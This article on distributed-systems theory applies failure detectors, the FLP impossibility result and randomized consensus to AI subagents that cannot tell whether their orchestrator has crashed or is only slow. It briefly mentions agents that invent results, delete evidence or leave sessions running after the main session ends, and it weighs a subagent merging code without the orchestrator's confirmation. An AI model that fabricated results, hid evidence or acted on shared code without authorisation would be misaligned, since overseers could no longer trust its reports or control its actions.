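# Failure detectors and why a subagent cannot tell a crashed orchestrator from a slow one

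## Orchestrators, subagents and the ways one can fall silent

A failure detector is a component of a distributed system, in which separate programs work together by exchanging messages. It gives each program a list of the others that it should suspect of having crashed, and the list may be wrong. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) introduced the idea as a way to cope with an old difficulty, which is that it is hard to tell from a distance whether a program has stopped for good or is only very slow.

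AI agents now face the same difficulty. An AI agent is a language model that an ordinary program, usually called a harness, runs in a loop. The harness sends the model text, the model outputs a tool call, such as a command to run or a web search, and the harness executes it and returns the result. Many systems run several agents at once. An orchestrator is an agent that divides up a job, starts other agents, called subagents, to do the parts, and collects their results. When a subagent stops receiving messages from its orchestrator, it has to guess whether the orchestrator has crashed or is only slow, usually with little evidence.

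### What passes between them

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the orchestrator is the main conversation, and it starts a subagent by calling a tool. According to Anthropic's documentation, the orchestrator writes a delegation message that summarises the task. The subagent starts with a fresh context window (the text a model can take into account), which normally holds this message, the subagent's own standing instructions, the project's instructions, and a snapshot of the state of the code repository. It does not include the earlier conversation or the files the orchestrator has already read. The exception is a kind of subagent called a fork, which starts with a copy of the whole conversation up to the moment of forking. Once a subagent has started, the orchestrator can send it corrections, which it treats as normal direction, and the subagent sends back a report when it finishes.

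OpenAI's Agents API, through which developers build agents on models such as GPT-6 Astra, works in much the same way. The harness gives the main agent tools to create, message, wait for and interrupt subagents. Up to six subagents can run at once unless the developer changes the limit. Each subagent has its own context. If the developer provides a filesystem, all the agents share it, so a subagent might find a file the orchestrator has just written. But it still cannot look into the orchestrator's context to see what the orchestrator is doing.

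Designers deliberately keep a subagent's context separate from its orchestrator's. Anthropic recommends subagents for side tasks whose logs and search results would otherwise flood the main conversation. Most of a subagent's information about its orchestrator therefore comes from what the orchestrator sends. When a background subagent in Claude Code ends on an error from the model provider, the orchestrator receives a message that names the error, but a subagent generally has to infer the orchestrator's troubles from missing messages.

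A subagent faces the problem of telling a crashed orchestrator from a slow one only if the subagent itself is still running. Claude Code has an experimental feature called agent teams, in which a lead session directs several "teammates". By default they all run inside the lead's terminal, and Anthropic notes that a teammate's background work cannot outlive the lead's process. If that process dies, no teammate is left running to detect the failure. Teammates can also run in their own terminal panes, and the documentation warns that these terminal sessions sometimes persist after the main session has ended. The problem therefore arises when agents run in separate sessions like these or on different machines.

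### The words the theory uses

Distributed-systems theory calls any participant that computes and exchanges messages a process, a description that fits orchestrators and subagents fairly well. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties that the two kinds of system share: members work from local information, communicate by messages, work at the same time, and can fail. The fit is poor, according to the paper, where agents write to each other in natural language, which can be ambiguous, and where they fail by getting the meaning of something wrong. Under the 1996 theory, an orchestrator that has misread its own plan and lost track of a waiting subagent still counts as running correctly.

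A message is anything one process sends another, such as a task, correction, confirmation or report. A process crashes when it stops early and takes no further steps, and in the basic theory it never returns. Crashed agents often do return, because their conversations are saved on disk. For example, Anthropic describes a supervisor program that restarts a Claude Code background session whose process has exited unexpectedly. A variant of the theory called crash-recovery covers this case, since a crashed process may restart from saved state.

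An asynchronous system has no upper bound on how long a message takes, how far clocks drift apart, or how long a process needs for a single step, so no delay can prove that a process has crashed. The lack of a limit on step time is a plausible assumption for agents, because a single step can include waiting for an answer from a person who has gone home for the weekend. How long agents take in practice has to be measured.

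A heartbeat is a message sent at regular intervals to show that the sender is running. A timeout is the length of silence after which a process begins to suspect another. The textbook *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) uses the term "suspect" to stress that a failure detector's output is only a hint. A process can also withdraw a suspicion. In a scheme that Chandra and Toueg outline, every process regularly sends the others an "is-alive" message. If a process waits too long for one, it adds the sender to its list of suspects. If the message arrives later, the process removes the sender from the list and allows that sender more time in future.

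Some agent systems already use heartbeats. In *HearthNet* (2026), a design for running a smart home with several agents, a root agent marks a manager agent as unresponsive when its heartbeat is missing for two consecutive intervals (60 seconds by default). This lets the top agent monitor the ones below it, but a subagent needs to monitor the orchestrator above it. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that would allow this. Every agent would send heartbeats to a status server, and any authorised observer, including another agent, could read the result.

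### Causes of silence

According to the same proposal, a crashed or hung agent "looks just like a slow one". When any of the following events happens, a subagent may notice only that the orchestrator's messages have stopped.

- The orchestrator has crashed. Its process has failed, or somebody has switched off the machine it ran on.
- It is in the middle of a long model call, and its loop does nothing else until the answer arrives.
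- It has run into a rate limit, the cap that a model provider puts on requests over a period, or has used up its budget. Agents in a Claude Code team may sit waiting to retry a failed request.
- A tool call is blocked, perhaps because the service behind it is down. Claude Code reads messages from other sessions between tool calls, as Anthropic explains, so a worried question from another session goes unread for just as long.
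- It is waiting for a person to approve something. A Claude Code background session that has paused on a permission prompt keeps running until somebody answers.
- It is waiting for another agent to which it has passed part of the work.
- It did send a message, and the message was lost. Between Claude Code sessions, a message may need a person's approval before delivery, and by default the software drops it if nobody answers within five minutes. In agent teams an automatic check can block a message before it reaches the recipient. Older versions had a cruder fault, in which one malformed entry in an agent's mailbox file blocked delivery until the user deleted the file.
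- Something has cut the connection. A message to a Claude Code session on a disconnected machine arrives only once that machine reconnects.
- The orchestrator has crashed, restarted and can no longer find the subagent by name. In Claude Code this can happen when the name dates from before the last compaction, the step in which the software condenses a long conversation to save space.

A deliberate stop can also look like a crash or a delay, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that an orchestrator signal its subagents to shut down when it is shut down, and that orphaned agents have a time limit.

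Theorists have proved that a process cannot tell from silence alone whether another has crashed or is just slow. Subagents face a further problem that the theorists' models usually exclude. In Chandra and Toueg's model, a reliable channel connects every pair of processes, so a message may be late but is never lost. Agent products hold messages back, refuse them and drop them, sometimes for good security reasons. So a subagent that has received no confirmation cannot conclude that the orchestrator didn't send one.

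What a subagent can infer from a missing heartbeat depends on which part of the orchestrator sends it. Gosmar and colleagues recommend sending heartbeats from the agent's main work loop. If a tool call or model call blocks that loop, the heartbeats stop too, and the subagent cannot rule out any of the possible causes. An independent thread (a part of the program that runs alongside the main loop) would keep sending heartbeats during a long call. Silence would then point more strongly to a crash or a broken connection, but an orchestrator that was permanently stuck would still look healthy. The proposal also notes that an observer who sees only the conversation can tell that an agent has gone quiet, but not whether it is waiting for a slow model response, waiting for somebody else or completely stalled.

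### A subagent with a change to merge

Suppose an orchestrator asks a subagent to test a code change and merge it into the main branch once the orchestrator confirms. The subagent runs in the background. In Claude Code, a foreground subagent blocks the main conversation until it finishes, so the orchestrator could not send a confirmation partway through. The orchestrator's main loop sends heartbeats, which have arrived every 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about two thirds last between 8 and 12 seconds, and about one in forty lasts longer than 14.

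The tests pass, and the subagent reports this. Then the heartbeats stop, with no confirmation.

At 14 seconds the next heartbeat is noticeably late. At 25 seconds a server that followed the Agent Status Protocol would mark the orchestrator as unreachable. The proposal sets this limit at two and a half heartbeat intervals, enough to tolerate one lost heartbeat and some variation in network delay. The server would mark the orchestrator as crashed only if a supervising program, or an adapter reporting on the agent's behalf, had detected an abnormal end.

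The subagent has four options. It can wait, listening for the orchestrator while it runs any tests still worth running. It can pause all work but stay ready to resume. It can save the tested change and a note of the results where a person or a restarted orchestrator can find them, then exit. Or it can merge the change, reasoning that the tests passed and the confirmation was probably on its way.

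Database designers have known a similar problem for decades. *The Failure Detector Abstraction*, by Freiling, Guerraoui and Kuznetsov, describes three-phase commit, a protocol in which a coordinator asks several processes to vote on whether to make a transaction permanent. A process that has not yet received the request to vote can safely give up when its timeout expires, because it could have made the transaction fail by voting no. A process that has voted yes, which is effectively the subagent's position, must wait for the coordinator's decision, and without a timeout a crash can leave it waiting forever.

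One of the two ways the subagent can now be wrong is false suspicion, which means suspecting that an orchestrator has crashed when it is still running. The orchestrator may only be waiting for a person to approve a command. If the subagent saves its work and exits, the confirmation arrives too late and someone has to start the job again, which is a nuisance. If it merges its work into the shared code, it may be merging a change that the orchestrator was about to reject.

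Missed detection means not suspecting, or not yet suspecting, an orchestrator that has crashed. The subagent keeps waiting for a confirmation that will never arrive, while other people alter the code around the change and the test results go out of date. Any timeout causes some delay. With a limit of 25 seconds and heartbeats about 10 seconds apart, a crash goes unnoticed for roughly 15 to 25 seconds, depending on when in the interval it happens. A shorter limit would reduce that delay but produce more false suspicions. Freiling and colleagues advise engineers to make a timeout "as large as necessary but as small as possible", which is sound advice but doesn't give the subagent a specific value to use.

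## Why silence cannot prove a crash

If message delays have no upper limit, no timeout, however long, can prove that a silent orchestrator has crashed. The argument compares two runs, each a complete possible history of the system.

### Two runs that look the same

The subagent whose tests have passed is waiting for permission to merge, and it follows some rule for deciding when to declare that the orchestrator has crashed. The rule might be a 25-second timeout or something much more complex, but any such rule can use only what the subagent has observed: its instructions, the messages it has sent and received, and the readings of its own clock.

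In run A, the orchestrator crashes just after sending a heartbeat, and the subagent receives nothing more. Under any useful rule, the subagent must declare a crash at some time T, or it will wait forever.

In run B, the orchestrator sends the same heartbeat and does not crash, but its next message arrives only after T, perhaps because it is waiting for someone to approve a command. An asynchronous system allows this delay however large T is.

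Until T, the subagent observes exactly the same things in both runs, so the rule makes it declare a crash in both, even though the orchestrator in run B hasn't crashed. A 26-second silence causes this mistake if the limit is 25 seconds, and a 61-minute silence causes it even if the designers raise the limit to an hour. A rule can avoid the mistake only if it never has the subagent declare a crash because of silence, but then the subagent never detects the crash in run A.

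Run B is an ordinary event for agents. If an orchestrator's process dies and restarts an hour later, a subagent that declared it permanently gone was wrong.

Sending more pings cannot prove a crash either. If the subagent pings the orchestrator every ten seconds, nobody answers in run A, and in run B the pings or the replies are delayed, so nothing arrives before T. According to Harvard's lecture notes *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility*, a program cannot assume a failure even after 10,000,000 attempts to receive a message. Repeated pings are useful when each could be lost independently, because message loss then becomes a less likely explanation for the silence. They help little when a tool call is blocking the orchestrator, because every ping waits for the same call to end.

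A cleverer subagent could guess better, but it still could not prove from silence that the orchestrator had crashed. It might remember that the orchestrator was about to start a test suite that usually takes forty minutes, and so wait longer. If 99 out of 100 silences like this one had come from crashes, the subagent would usually be right to presume a crash. But the two-run argument applies however much the subagent's rule can compute, because it requires only that the same observations lead to the same answer or, if the subagent chooses partly at random, to the same odds of each answer.

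### What a reply proves

Suppose the subagent starts to suspect at noon that the orchestrator has crashed, sends it a question, and gets an answer at 12:05. In the appendix to their 1996 paper, Chandra and Toueg treat such a reply as proof that the process that replied had not crashed at noon. They think it reasonable to require a failure detector to drop its suspicion after such evidence, and they call this property repentance.

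A late reply proves that the orchestrator was slow rather than crashed only if a crashed process never returns. An orchestrator that can restart might have crashed at 11:59 and come back at 12:03, in which case the reply proves only that it was running when it sent the reply. It could have crashed before the reply arrived.

No message from the orchestrator can prove that it is down now, because a crashed process sends nothing. A shutdown notice helps with orderly stops, but the orchestrator is still running when it sends one, and it gives no notice before a crash.

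Chandra and Toueg's appendix also contains a definition of knowledge that makes the two-run argument very short. Two moments, in the same run or in different runs, are indistinguishable to a process p if p has observed the same things up to each of them. The process knows a statement b at some moment if b is true at every moment that p cannot distinguish from it. In symbols, with R for a run and t for a time:

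(R, t) ⊨ Kₚ(b) if and only if (R′, t′) ⊨ b for every (R′, t′) ∼ₚ (R, t)

The sign ⊨ means that the statement on its right is true at the moment on its left. Kₚ(b) means "p knows b", and ∼ₚ between two moments means that p cannot tell them apart.

At time T in run A, the orchestrator has crashed. But the subagent cannot tell this moment from time T in run B, where the orchestrator has not crashed. So in run A the subagent does not know that the orchestrator has crashed, even though it would be correct to suspect it. Since an asynchronous system always allows a run like B, the subagent never learns of the crash.

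Chandy and Misra use the same definition in *How Processes Learn* (1985) and reach the result by a more general route. They show that a process can learn a fact about another process's own state only by receiving a message, and that the chain of messages must start at the other process after the fact has become true. A crashed process cannot start such a chain. The others therefore remain "unsure" at all points, which in their terms means that they know neither that the process has failed nor that it hasn't. It follows that the subagent gains nothing by asking its fellow subagents, whose information would also have to come from the orchestrator. (A program that can check the machine's list of running processes has a source of information outside this model.)

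Chandy and Misra's model leaves out time, so their proof covers only detection without timeouts. They note that traditional timeouts rely on assumptions about execution speeds and maximum message delay. If those assumptions hold, run B cannot happen and the argument fails.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define knowledge in essentially the same way and point out that it does not depend on a process's computing power. A process counts as knowing everything that follows from its observations, including things it would never work out. If a subagent does not know of a crash even in this generous sense, giving it a better model will not change that.

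### The theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson

Suppose three subagents have lost contact with the same orchestrator and have to choose between continuing without it and waiting. If one merges its work while the others wait for instructions, the shared code may end up in a state that none of them expected. They need consensus, meaning that all the running processes settle on one proposed value and do not change it afterwards. One of the three might also crash while they are deciding.

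Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous system if even one process may crash. A protocol here is a set of rules for exchanging messages and making a decision. People usually call this result FLP.

In their model, each process starts with an input of 0 or 1 and can set its output only once. Its current state and the message it receives determine what it does next. The message system delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but it may take any length of time and deliver messages in any order. The processes have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use timeouts, and they cannot detect when another process has died.

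The theorem applies to protocols that can decide either 0 or 1 but never produce both decisions in the same run. Every such protocol has at least one run in which no process ever decides, even though at most one process fails and every message to a running process arrives.

The theorem is stronger because it assumes reliable messages. *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility*, from The Paper Trail, explains that a problem that is unsolvable when few things can go wrong is also unsolvable when more can. The theorem therefore still applies to agent products, which sometimes drop messages.

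*Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet* (2026) criticizes the common use of the FLP theorem as proof that "distributed consensus is impossible", when it is a result about one particular model of a system. The theorem also doesn't establish how often a protocol will fail. According to The Paper Trail, designers can make the chance of an endless run as small as they like.

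When the crash happens also matters. Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that works when some processes are dead from the start, provided that a majority are alive and none of them dies while it runs. With five subagents, each would announce itself and wait to hear from two others. Each would then send everyone a report of its vote and the subagents it had heard from, and wait for the same report from every subagent it had heard from or learned of through these reports. They could then all identify the same core group of at least three and apply an agreed rule to that group's votes. If a subagent crashed partway through, the others could wait forever for its report.

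### The proof

The system's state consists of every process's memory and all messages in transit. A state is undecided if both outcomes are still possible from it (Fischer and colleagues call this bivalent), and committed if only one is, even if no process has detected this yet. The proof assumes that some protocol always reaches a decision despite one crash, and derives a contradiction.

**In at least one starting state, the votes alone don't settle the outcome.** Suppose three subagents each vote 1 to carry on or 0 to wait, and consider the starting votes 000, 001, 011 and 111, each of which differs from the next by one vote. Any sensible protocol chooses 0 from the first and 1 from the last. If the votes alone always settled the outcome, some two neighbouring starts would have to lead to different decisions. Suppose these are 001 and 011, which differ only in the middle subagent's vote.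 If that subagent crashes before sending anything, the other two never learn how it voted, so they behave identically from both starts and reach the same decision. This contradicts the assumption that the two starts lead to different decisions.

**Steps at different processes commute.** If two subagents each receive a waiting message, the system ends up in the same state whichever subagent receives its message first.

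Fischer and colleagues show that when the system is undecided and a message is waiting, there is always some order of steps that delivers the message and leaves the system still undecided. Other steps may have to come before the delivery.

Suppose instead that e always commits the system, however long it is delayed. Since both outcomes were possible at the start, e must commit the system to 0 at some points and to 1 at others. So there must be two states, one step apart, where e has opposite effects. Say e commits the system to 0 in the earlier state and to 1 in the later one, and call the step between them f.

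If f happens at a process other than p, doing e and then f produces the same state as doing f and then e. But e alone commits the system to 0, and f followed by e commits it to 1, so this one state would have to lead to both outcomes.

If f also happens at p, suppose p falls silent in the earlier state. The protocol has to survive a crash, so the others must eventually decide without p. But p may only be slow. If the others decide on 0, p can resume and take step f and then step e, which commits the system to 1. If they decide on 1, p can resume and take step e alone, which commits the system to 0. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so at least one possible timing of e leaves the system undecided.

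**The system can stay undecided forever.** Suppose a scheduler controls the order of steps, starting from the undecided state, and keeps the processes in a queue. It picks the process at the front and delivers that process's oldest waiting message, or gives it an empty step if it has none. The scheduler arranges the other steps so that the system is still undecided after this one, then moves the process to the back of the queue and repeats. Every process keeps running and every message arrives, but no process ever decides.

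Nobody crashes in this run either. The protocol fails because it has to allow for a crash that never happens.

### How the theorem differs from the two-run argument

The two results are easy to confuse because both depend on the fact that a crashed process and a slow one look alike. The two-run argument concerns whether a single observer's verdict is true, and the observer makes its mistake within a finite time. FLP concerns whether a group will ever settle on one answer, true or false. Three subagents might all agree that the orchestrator has crashed and be wrong. Or the orchestrator might really have crashed, and the subagents, having started with different opinions, might never reach a decision.

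The two-run argument appears in the proof of FLP, at the point where p falls silent and the others have to decide without knowing whether it will resume. Conversely, a failure detector that never erred would make consensus solvable, and Chandra and Toueg give a protocol that would work with one. For n − 1 rounds, each of the n processes passes on the proposals it has seen. In every round it waits for a message from each process that its detector does not suspect. The processes then compare lists, strike out any proposal that is missing from somebody's list, and choose the first one left. With a perfect detector, no process would wait forever for a crashed one or stop waiting for a live one too soon.

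Such a protocol would contradict FLP, so no algorithm can provide a perfect detector in an asynchronous system. The two-run argument already showed this more simply, but FLP also rules out building detectors that make many mistakes in a fully asynchronous system, because Chandra and Toueg found that these would be enough for consensus too.

Subagents might want to agree on whether their orchestrator has failed, and to be right. Chandra and Toueg discuss this problem as Terminating Reliable Broadcast. A sender, here the orchestrator, is supposed to send one message, such as "merge", to every process. Every running process must eventually deliver either that message or a notice that the sender is faulty. They must all deliver the same thing, and they may deliver the notice only if the sender does fail. Weaker detectors that suffice for consensus do not suffice for this, even if at most one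 process crashes. So it is harder for subagents to agree correctly that their orchestrator has failed than to agree on what to do next.

Acting at the same instant is harder still. Halpern and Moses show that it requires common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message adds at most one level. A subagent that sends "I am stopping at five" doesn't know that the message arrived until it gets an acknowledgement, and the sender of the acknowledgement doesn't know whether that arrived either. They prove that when delivery times have no bound, messages cannot create common knowledge. A shared clock is a partial exception, since everyone who can read it knows when it is five, and subagents could have arranged in advance to stop then. Consensus does not require simultaneous action, so the impossibility of common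 knowledge does not by itself rule consensus out.

### Does the theorem apply to language-model agents?

In *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem* (2026), verification researcher Kiran Gopinathan argues that the FLP impossibility result applies to AI agents writing software together. He is answering colleagues who expect the next generation of models to solve agents' coordination problems. A request such as "an app to track recipes" fits many different programs, so agents that each write a part must agree on one interpretation, which in his view is a consensus problem. He argues that two of FLP's assumptions hold. Delivery is asynchronous, because an agent may not see a message until it has finished reasoning or a tool call has ended. Agents can also crash, for instance by starting a command that never finishes or by killing their own process. He concludes that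 agents, however intelligent, can never guarantee both safety (the software is well formed and meets the request) and liveness (they always reach agreement).

*Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (Meiklejohn, 2026) gives further examples of unannounced failures, such as agents that reach their context limit or stop responding mid-task, and compares these failures to the crash-recovery model. Recovery does not avoid the FLP impossibility result, because a process that stops and later resumes with its memory intact is a slow process in the 1985 model.

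Whether the system is asynchronous depends more on the harness. If a developer put a firm time limit on every model call, tool call, human approval and message delivery, delay would be bounded and the theorem would no longer apply. Without limits on all of these, Gopinathan's assumption is reasonable.

Gopinathan's comparison between writing software and consensus is looser. In the 1985 model, a process sets its output once and cannot change it. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) notes that language-model agents keep revising their answers as they read one another's reasoning, so they may agree by coincidence and then disagree again. It calls the classical assumptions "fundamentally incompatible" with such agents. Gopinathan's example of failed consensus is agents that repeatedly undo each other's design decisions. They do fail to agree, but this isn't evidence for the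 theorem, which is about protocols that never produce conflicting decisions and shows that unlucky timing can prevent them from deciding. Agents that overwrite each other's work may not be following any such protocol.

An orchestrator would normally stop such a loop by making the choice itself. But as The Paper Trail notes, having one process always decide for everybody is no solution if that process might fail. The theorem fits subagents with a silent orchestrator better than it fits software development in general, because the subagents have lost the agent that would have decided, the question is a plain yes or no, and a merge into shared code is hard to undo.

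Gopinathan states the theorem as a limit on reaching consensus "in bounded time". The original is stronger, since it shows that in some run the processes never decide. His statement also includes the word "deterministic", but he doesn't check whether agents are deterministic. They usually aren't, because language models normally sample each word from a range of likely ones.

Gopinathan's main point is that better models will not remove the limit, and he is right about FLP. Fischer and colleagues already allow each process unlimited memory and any rules for choosing its next step, so their theorem covers more capable models too. Gopinathan's second example is less convincing. He compares agents that misread a request to Byzantine processes, which may behave in any way, and cites a classical result that a group can tolerate only about one third of its members being Byzantine. Better models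 would not change that limit, but they would probably misread fewer requests, so more groups would stay within it.

### Random choices help with agreement but not with detection

Fischer and colleagues suggested getting around their own theorem by requiring a decision only "with probability 1". Ben-Or had already described a protocol that does this in *Another Advantage of Free Choice* (1983). It works as long as a majority of the processes keep running, even if an adversary who knows everything about the system controls the order of events.

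For three subagents, at most one of which may crash, the version in Decentralized Thoughts' *Asynchronous Agreement Part Two* (2022) goes as follows.

1. Each subagent sends its vote to all three, itself included, and waits until it has two votes.
2. If the two votes match, it sends everyone a second message naming that vote. Otherwise it sends a blank.
3. It waits for two of these second messages. If both name the same vote, it decides on that vote. If both are blank, it tosses a coin to choose its next vote. If only one of them names a vote, it adopts that vote.
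4. It begins the next round.

No two subagents can decide on different votes. To name a vote in its second message, a subagent must have received that vote from two of the three subagents. Any two pairs of subagents share a member, and each member sends only one vote per round, so no two second messages in a round can name different votes. If one subagent decides, two subagents must have named its choice, and the others will hear from at least one of those two. Every subagent still running therefore enters the next round with the same vote and decides on it.

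Without the coin, the endless schedule in the FLP proof would keep this protocol from ever reaching a decision. That schedule works only if the votes stay split, and nobody can arrange in advance how coins will fall. If all three subagents toss, their coins all match one time in four.

Aguilera and Toueg (2012), in *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm*, call Ben-Or's algorithm the simplest and most elegant of its kind. However, *Rabia* (2021), a design for keeping copies of a service in step, notes that the original algorithm's average delay grows exponentially with the number of participants, because each tosses its own coin. Eleven coins tossed together all match only once in 1,024 tries on average.

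"With probability 1" is slightly weaker than "always". The survey *Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus* (2024) explains that such a protocol might never finish, but the probability of this is zero and the expected time to finish is finite. The endless runs still exist, as *Randomized protocols for asynchronous consensus* points out, so FLP remains true, but they don't matter in practice to anyone who accepts a probabilistic guarantee. Gopinathan's conclusion therefore holds for guarantees that cover every possible run, but agents could reach consensus with probability 1.

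The randomness in a language model's output will not do this by itself, because it has to enter at the right step of a protocol that the agents follow. A model asked to flip a coin may also answer "heads" nearly every time, which would make the protocol almost deterministic again. The harness could instead run the protocol in ordinary code with a random number generator. There is some evidence against relying on the models to run it. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) studied groups with some Byzantine members and found that prompted agents could fail to agree even when the faulty members were few enough for a known algorithm to succeed. Agents that don't carry out a protocol lose its guarantee, but they are still subject to any impossibility theorem whose assumptions they meet.

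Randomness doesn't help a subagent detect a crash, because a coin toss contains no information about the orchestrator. Halpern and Moses count a process's own tosses as part of what it has observed, so for any given sequence of tosses, runs A and B still look the same to the subagent.

The same reasoning applies to a subagent that decides partly at random. Suppose that in run A, where the orchestrator has crashed, the subagent declares a crash by time T with probability 0.99. In run B, the orchestrator is only slow, and its next message arrives after T. Until then the subagent has the same observations as in run A and makes its random choices in the same way, so it wrongly declares a crash with probability 0.99. Changing the subagent to reduce this probability to 0.5 also reduces its chance of detecting the real crash by T to 0.5.

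A group can't solve the problem by voting either. If all three subagents suspect the orchestrator in run B, Ben-Or's protocol lets them agree in the first round, without using the coin, that it has crashed. But the orchestrator is still running and waiting for somebody to approve a command.

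## Unreliable failure detectors and what they guarantee

No algorithm can detect crashes reliably in an asynchronous system, so Chandra and Toueg asked how unreliable a failure detector can be and still be useful. In their model, each process can consult its own detector module at every step for a list of processes suspected to have crashed. These lists can change at any time and differ between processes, so one subagent may suspect the orchestrator while another does not.

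Chandra and Toueg define a detector by the guarantees its lists of suspected processes meet, and leave its implementation open. A designer can then prove an algorithm correct from those guarantees alone, and check separately whether a given timeout on a given network provides them.

### Completeness and accuracy

Completeness limits missed detection, and accuracy limits false suspicion. In the definitions below, a correct process is one that never crashes during the run.

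There are two completeness properties:

- **Strong completeness:** eventually every correct process permanently suspects every process that crashes.
- **Weak completeness:** eventually, for every process that crashes, at least one correct process permanently suspects it.

There are four accuracy properties:

- **Strong accuracy:** no process suspects another that has not crashed.
- **Weak accuracy:** there is at least one correct process that nobody ever suspects.
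- **Eventual strong accuracy:** after some time, no correct process suspects any other correct process.
- **Eventual weak accuracy:** after some time, there is at least one correct process that no correct process suspects.

Let F(t) be the set of processes that have crashed by time t, and H(q, t) the list of suspects that process q has at time t. Strong completeness, strong accuracy and eventual weak accuracy then look like this:

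- ∃t ∀p ∈ crashed ∀q ∈ correct ∀t′ ≥ t: p ∈ H(q, t′)
- ∀t ∀p, q ∉ F(t): p ∉ H(q, t)
- ∃t ∃p ∈ correct ∀t′ ≥ t ∀q ∈ correct: p ∉ H(q, t′)

"Eventually" sets no deadline. A detector that makes mistakes for a year and then stops making them satisfies eventual accuracy, even if no process can detect when the mistakes stopped.

Completeness and accuracy are each trivial to achieve alone, but it is difficult to have some of both together. As Larrea, Fernández and Arévalo point out in *On the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors in Partially Synchronous Systems*, a detector has strong completeness if every process permanently suspects every other, and strong accuracy if no process ever suspects any other. Neither detector has to receive any messages. A subagent that presumes from the start that its orchestrator is dead will never miss a crash, and one that waits forever will never suspect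 falsely, but neither has any information about the orchestrator.

These definitions cover only crashes. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) argues that classical detectors assume the wrong kinds of failure for AI agents and wrongly treat health as binary. Its examples include a failed plan that returns an HTTP success code, and agents that invent results or delete evidence. The criticism is fair when a crash detector is used as a general health monitor, but it applies less when the detector is only used to judge whether a silent orchestrator is still running.

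Theorists have also adapted detectors to other failures. Freiling and colleagues describe "muteness" detectors, which suspect a process that has stopped sending the messages a particular algorithm requires, even if it still sends others. That would suit a subagent whose orchestrator sends heartbeats but never sends the confirmation. For crash-recovery, some detectors output a counter for each process, which roughly indicates how often it has been suspected. A plain list of suspects cannot show that an orchestrator has crashed and restarted three times.

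### Eight classes that reduce to four

Combining each completeness property with each accuracy property gives eight classes of detector. The sign ◇ means "eventually".

| | Strong accuracy | Weak accuracy | Eventual strong accuracy | Eventual weak accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong completeness** | Perfect (P) | Strong (S) | Eventually perfect (◇P) | Eventually strong (◇S) |
| **Weak completeness** | Quasi-perfect (Q) | Weak (W) | Eventually quasi-perfect (◇Q) | Eventually weak (◇W) |

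Processes that can exchange messages can turn any detector in the bottom row into the one above it. Each process regularly sends its list of suspects to all processes. Each recipient adds those names to its own list and removes the sender's name, because the sender must have been running when it sent the message.

Subagents can turn weak completeness into strong completeness by sharing their lists of suspects. Suppose the orchestrator has crashed and only one of three subagents suspects it. The other two receive that subagent's list and add the orchestrator to their own. They never remove it, because no further message from the orchestrator arrives.

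The exchange also preserves accuracy. If nobody suspects a process, its name is on no list and cannot spread. If false suspicions of a correct process stop, old lists containing its name eventually stop arriving, and its next message then removes it from everyone's list. Chandra and Toueg therefore treat each class in the bottom row as equivalent to the one above it, which leaves four classes that differ only in accuracy.

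With one orchestrator and one subagent, the rows coincide anyway, because each has only one other process to watch it. In larger groups, the subagents need working channels between them to share their suspicions. If the harness lets subagents send messages only to the orchestrator, they cannot do so once it goes silent.

### The weakest class and why it is enough

The eventually weak class, ◇W, guarantees very little. Every crashed process must eventually be suspected permanently by at least one correct process, and there must be at least one correct process that all correct processes eventually stop suspecting for good. In a group of five processes that all keep running, the detector could keep adding four of them to the lists of suspects and removing them forever.

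Chandra and Toueg proved that this is still enough for consensus in an otherwise asynchronous system if a majority of the processes are correct. Their result shows how little information about crashes an asynchronous system needs to reach consensus.

Together with Vassos Hadzilacos they also proved that no weaker detector will do. The proof uses a detector called Ω, which eventually gives every process the name of the same correct process, a leader. Ω is equivalent to ◇S. Freiling and colleagues outline the argument, which shows how processes could extract a leader from any detector that makes consensus possible:

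1. The processes continually share their detectors' outputs, and each uses them to simulate many runs of the consensus algorithm. In one set of runs everybody votes 0, in the next only the first process votes 1, then the first two, and so on until everybody votes 1.
2. All the runs in the first set decide 0 and all those in the last decide 1, so the results must change somewhere in between. In the simplest case, they change from always 0 to always 1 when process i alone changes its vote.
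3. Process i must then be correct. If it had crashed, there would be simulated runs in which it took no steps. The others could not learn its vote in those runs, so they would decide the same way in both sets. The processes can safely choose i as their leader.

The argument is much longer when one set can lead to either decision. *Consensus using Asynchronous Failure Detectors* (2015) gives a more rigorous proof of the result for a precisely defined class of detectors.

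In practice, the promises need to hold only long enough for the algorithm to finish, but that length of time cannot be quantified in an asynchronous system.

### Agreement with a rotating coordinator

The algorithm that Chandra and Toueg use for ◇S works in rounds, and the processes take turns to be coordinator. Each process has a preference, which is at first its own proposal, and remembers the round in which it adopted it. Every round has four steps:

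1. Every process sends the coordinator its preference and the number of the round in which it adopted it (0 for its own proposal).
2. The coordinator waits until it has preferences from a majority, counting its own. It picks one with the highest round number and sends that to everybody.
3. Each process waits until it either receives the coordinator's choice or suspects the coordinator. If the choice arrives, the process adopts it and replies yes. If the process suspects the coordinator, it keeps its old preference and replies no.
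4. The coordinator waits for replies from a majority. If they are all yes, it announces the decision. If not, the next coordinator tries.

Any process that receives a decision forwards it to all the others before acting on it, so if the coordinator crashes halfway through announcing a decision, the others still receive it.

Suppose an orchestrator and two subagents, A and B, must agree on "continue" or "wait". The orchestrator coordinates the first round and picks "wait". A adopts "wait" and replies yes. The orchestrator's heartbeats reach B late, so B suspects a crash and replies no. If the first two replies the orchestrator receives are its own yes and A's, it announces "wait". If B's no is among the first two, the round ends without a decision.

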